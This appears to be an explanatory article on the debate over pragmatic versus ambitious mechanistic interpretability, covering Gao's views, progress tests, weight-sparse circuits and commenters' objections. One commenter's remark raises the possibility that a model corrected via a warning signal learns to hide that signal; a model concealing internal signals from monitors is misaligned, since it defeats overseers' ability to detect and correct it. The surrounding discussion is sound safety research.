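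The team also gives more general reasons to doubt that complete reverse engineering is feasible. Superposition can spread a feature over several layers, and models often compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes interventions hard to interpret. Modern systems also produce long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, which involves much more than a single next-word prediction. Networks designed to be readable have improved, but the team sees no sign that they will become cheap enough for the most capable models. It does not want ambitious work to stop and describes that work as "one bet among several". *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on the pragmatic approach.

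Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, defended the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, stressing that this was a personal view. Gao compares pragmatic methods to finding a fault in a program by printing a few values at a time. Full understanding would be more like using a debugger, which can reveal mistaken assumptions the programmer did not know about. It should also hold up better as models change, because someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

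The pneumonia team had rejected its neural network for a similar reason. The team could correct only the patterns it had found. Steering likewise addresses a problem someone has already identified.

Gao also disputes that ambitious work lacks a way to measure progress. One test replaces a model's activations with ones predicted from written explanations and checks whether performance falls. Another checks whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and plan to tighten them. As evidence of progress, Gao compares the name circuit in GPT-2, which needed more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, with circuits in weight-sparse models, which explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison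 favours the newer work, as Gao partly concedes, because OpenAI trained those models to be readable.

One commenter on the post doubts that full understanding is possible even in principle, because a capable model reflects more of the world's detail than any person could hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The commenter asks how aiming only for more reliable answers would differ from pragmatic work. Another commenter replies that pragmatic methods may ultimately achieve less. Developers who use a warning signal to correct a model may teach it to hide the signal, and a deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

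People outside the two teams disagree even more widely. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* rejects the attempt to reverse-engineer AI systems. Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools, argues in *on optimism for interpretability* that even the most advanced systems can be made understandable.

Gao and Google DeepMind differ less in practice than their titles suggest. Both want regular tests and accept that current methods explain only part of any large model. They disagree about what the tests should reward. Google DeepMind wants to judge ambitious work by its results on useful tasks, like any other approach. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this would favour whatever beats simpler methods now, and that research that improves understanding but has no immediate use would not survive.
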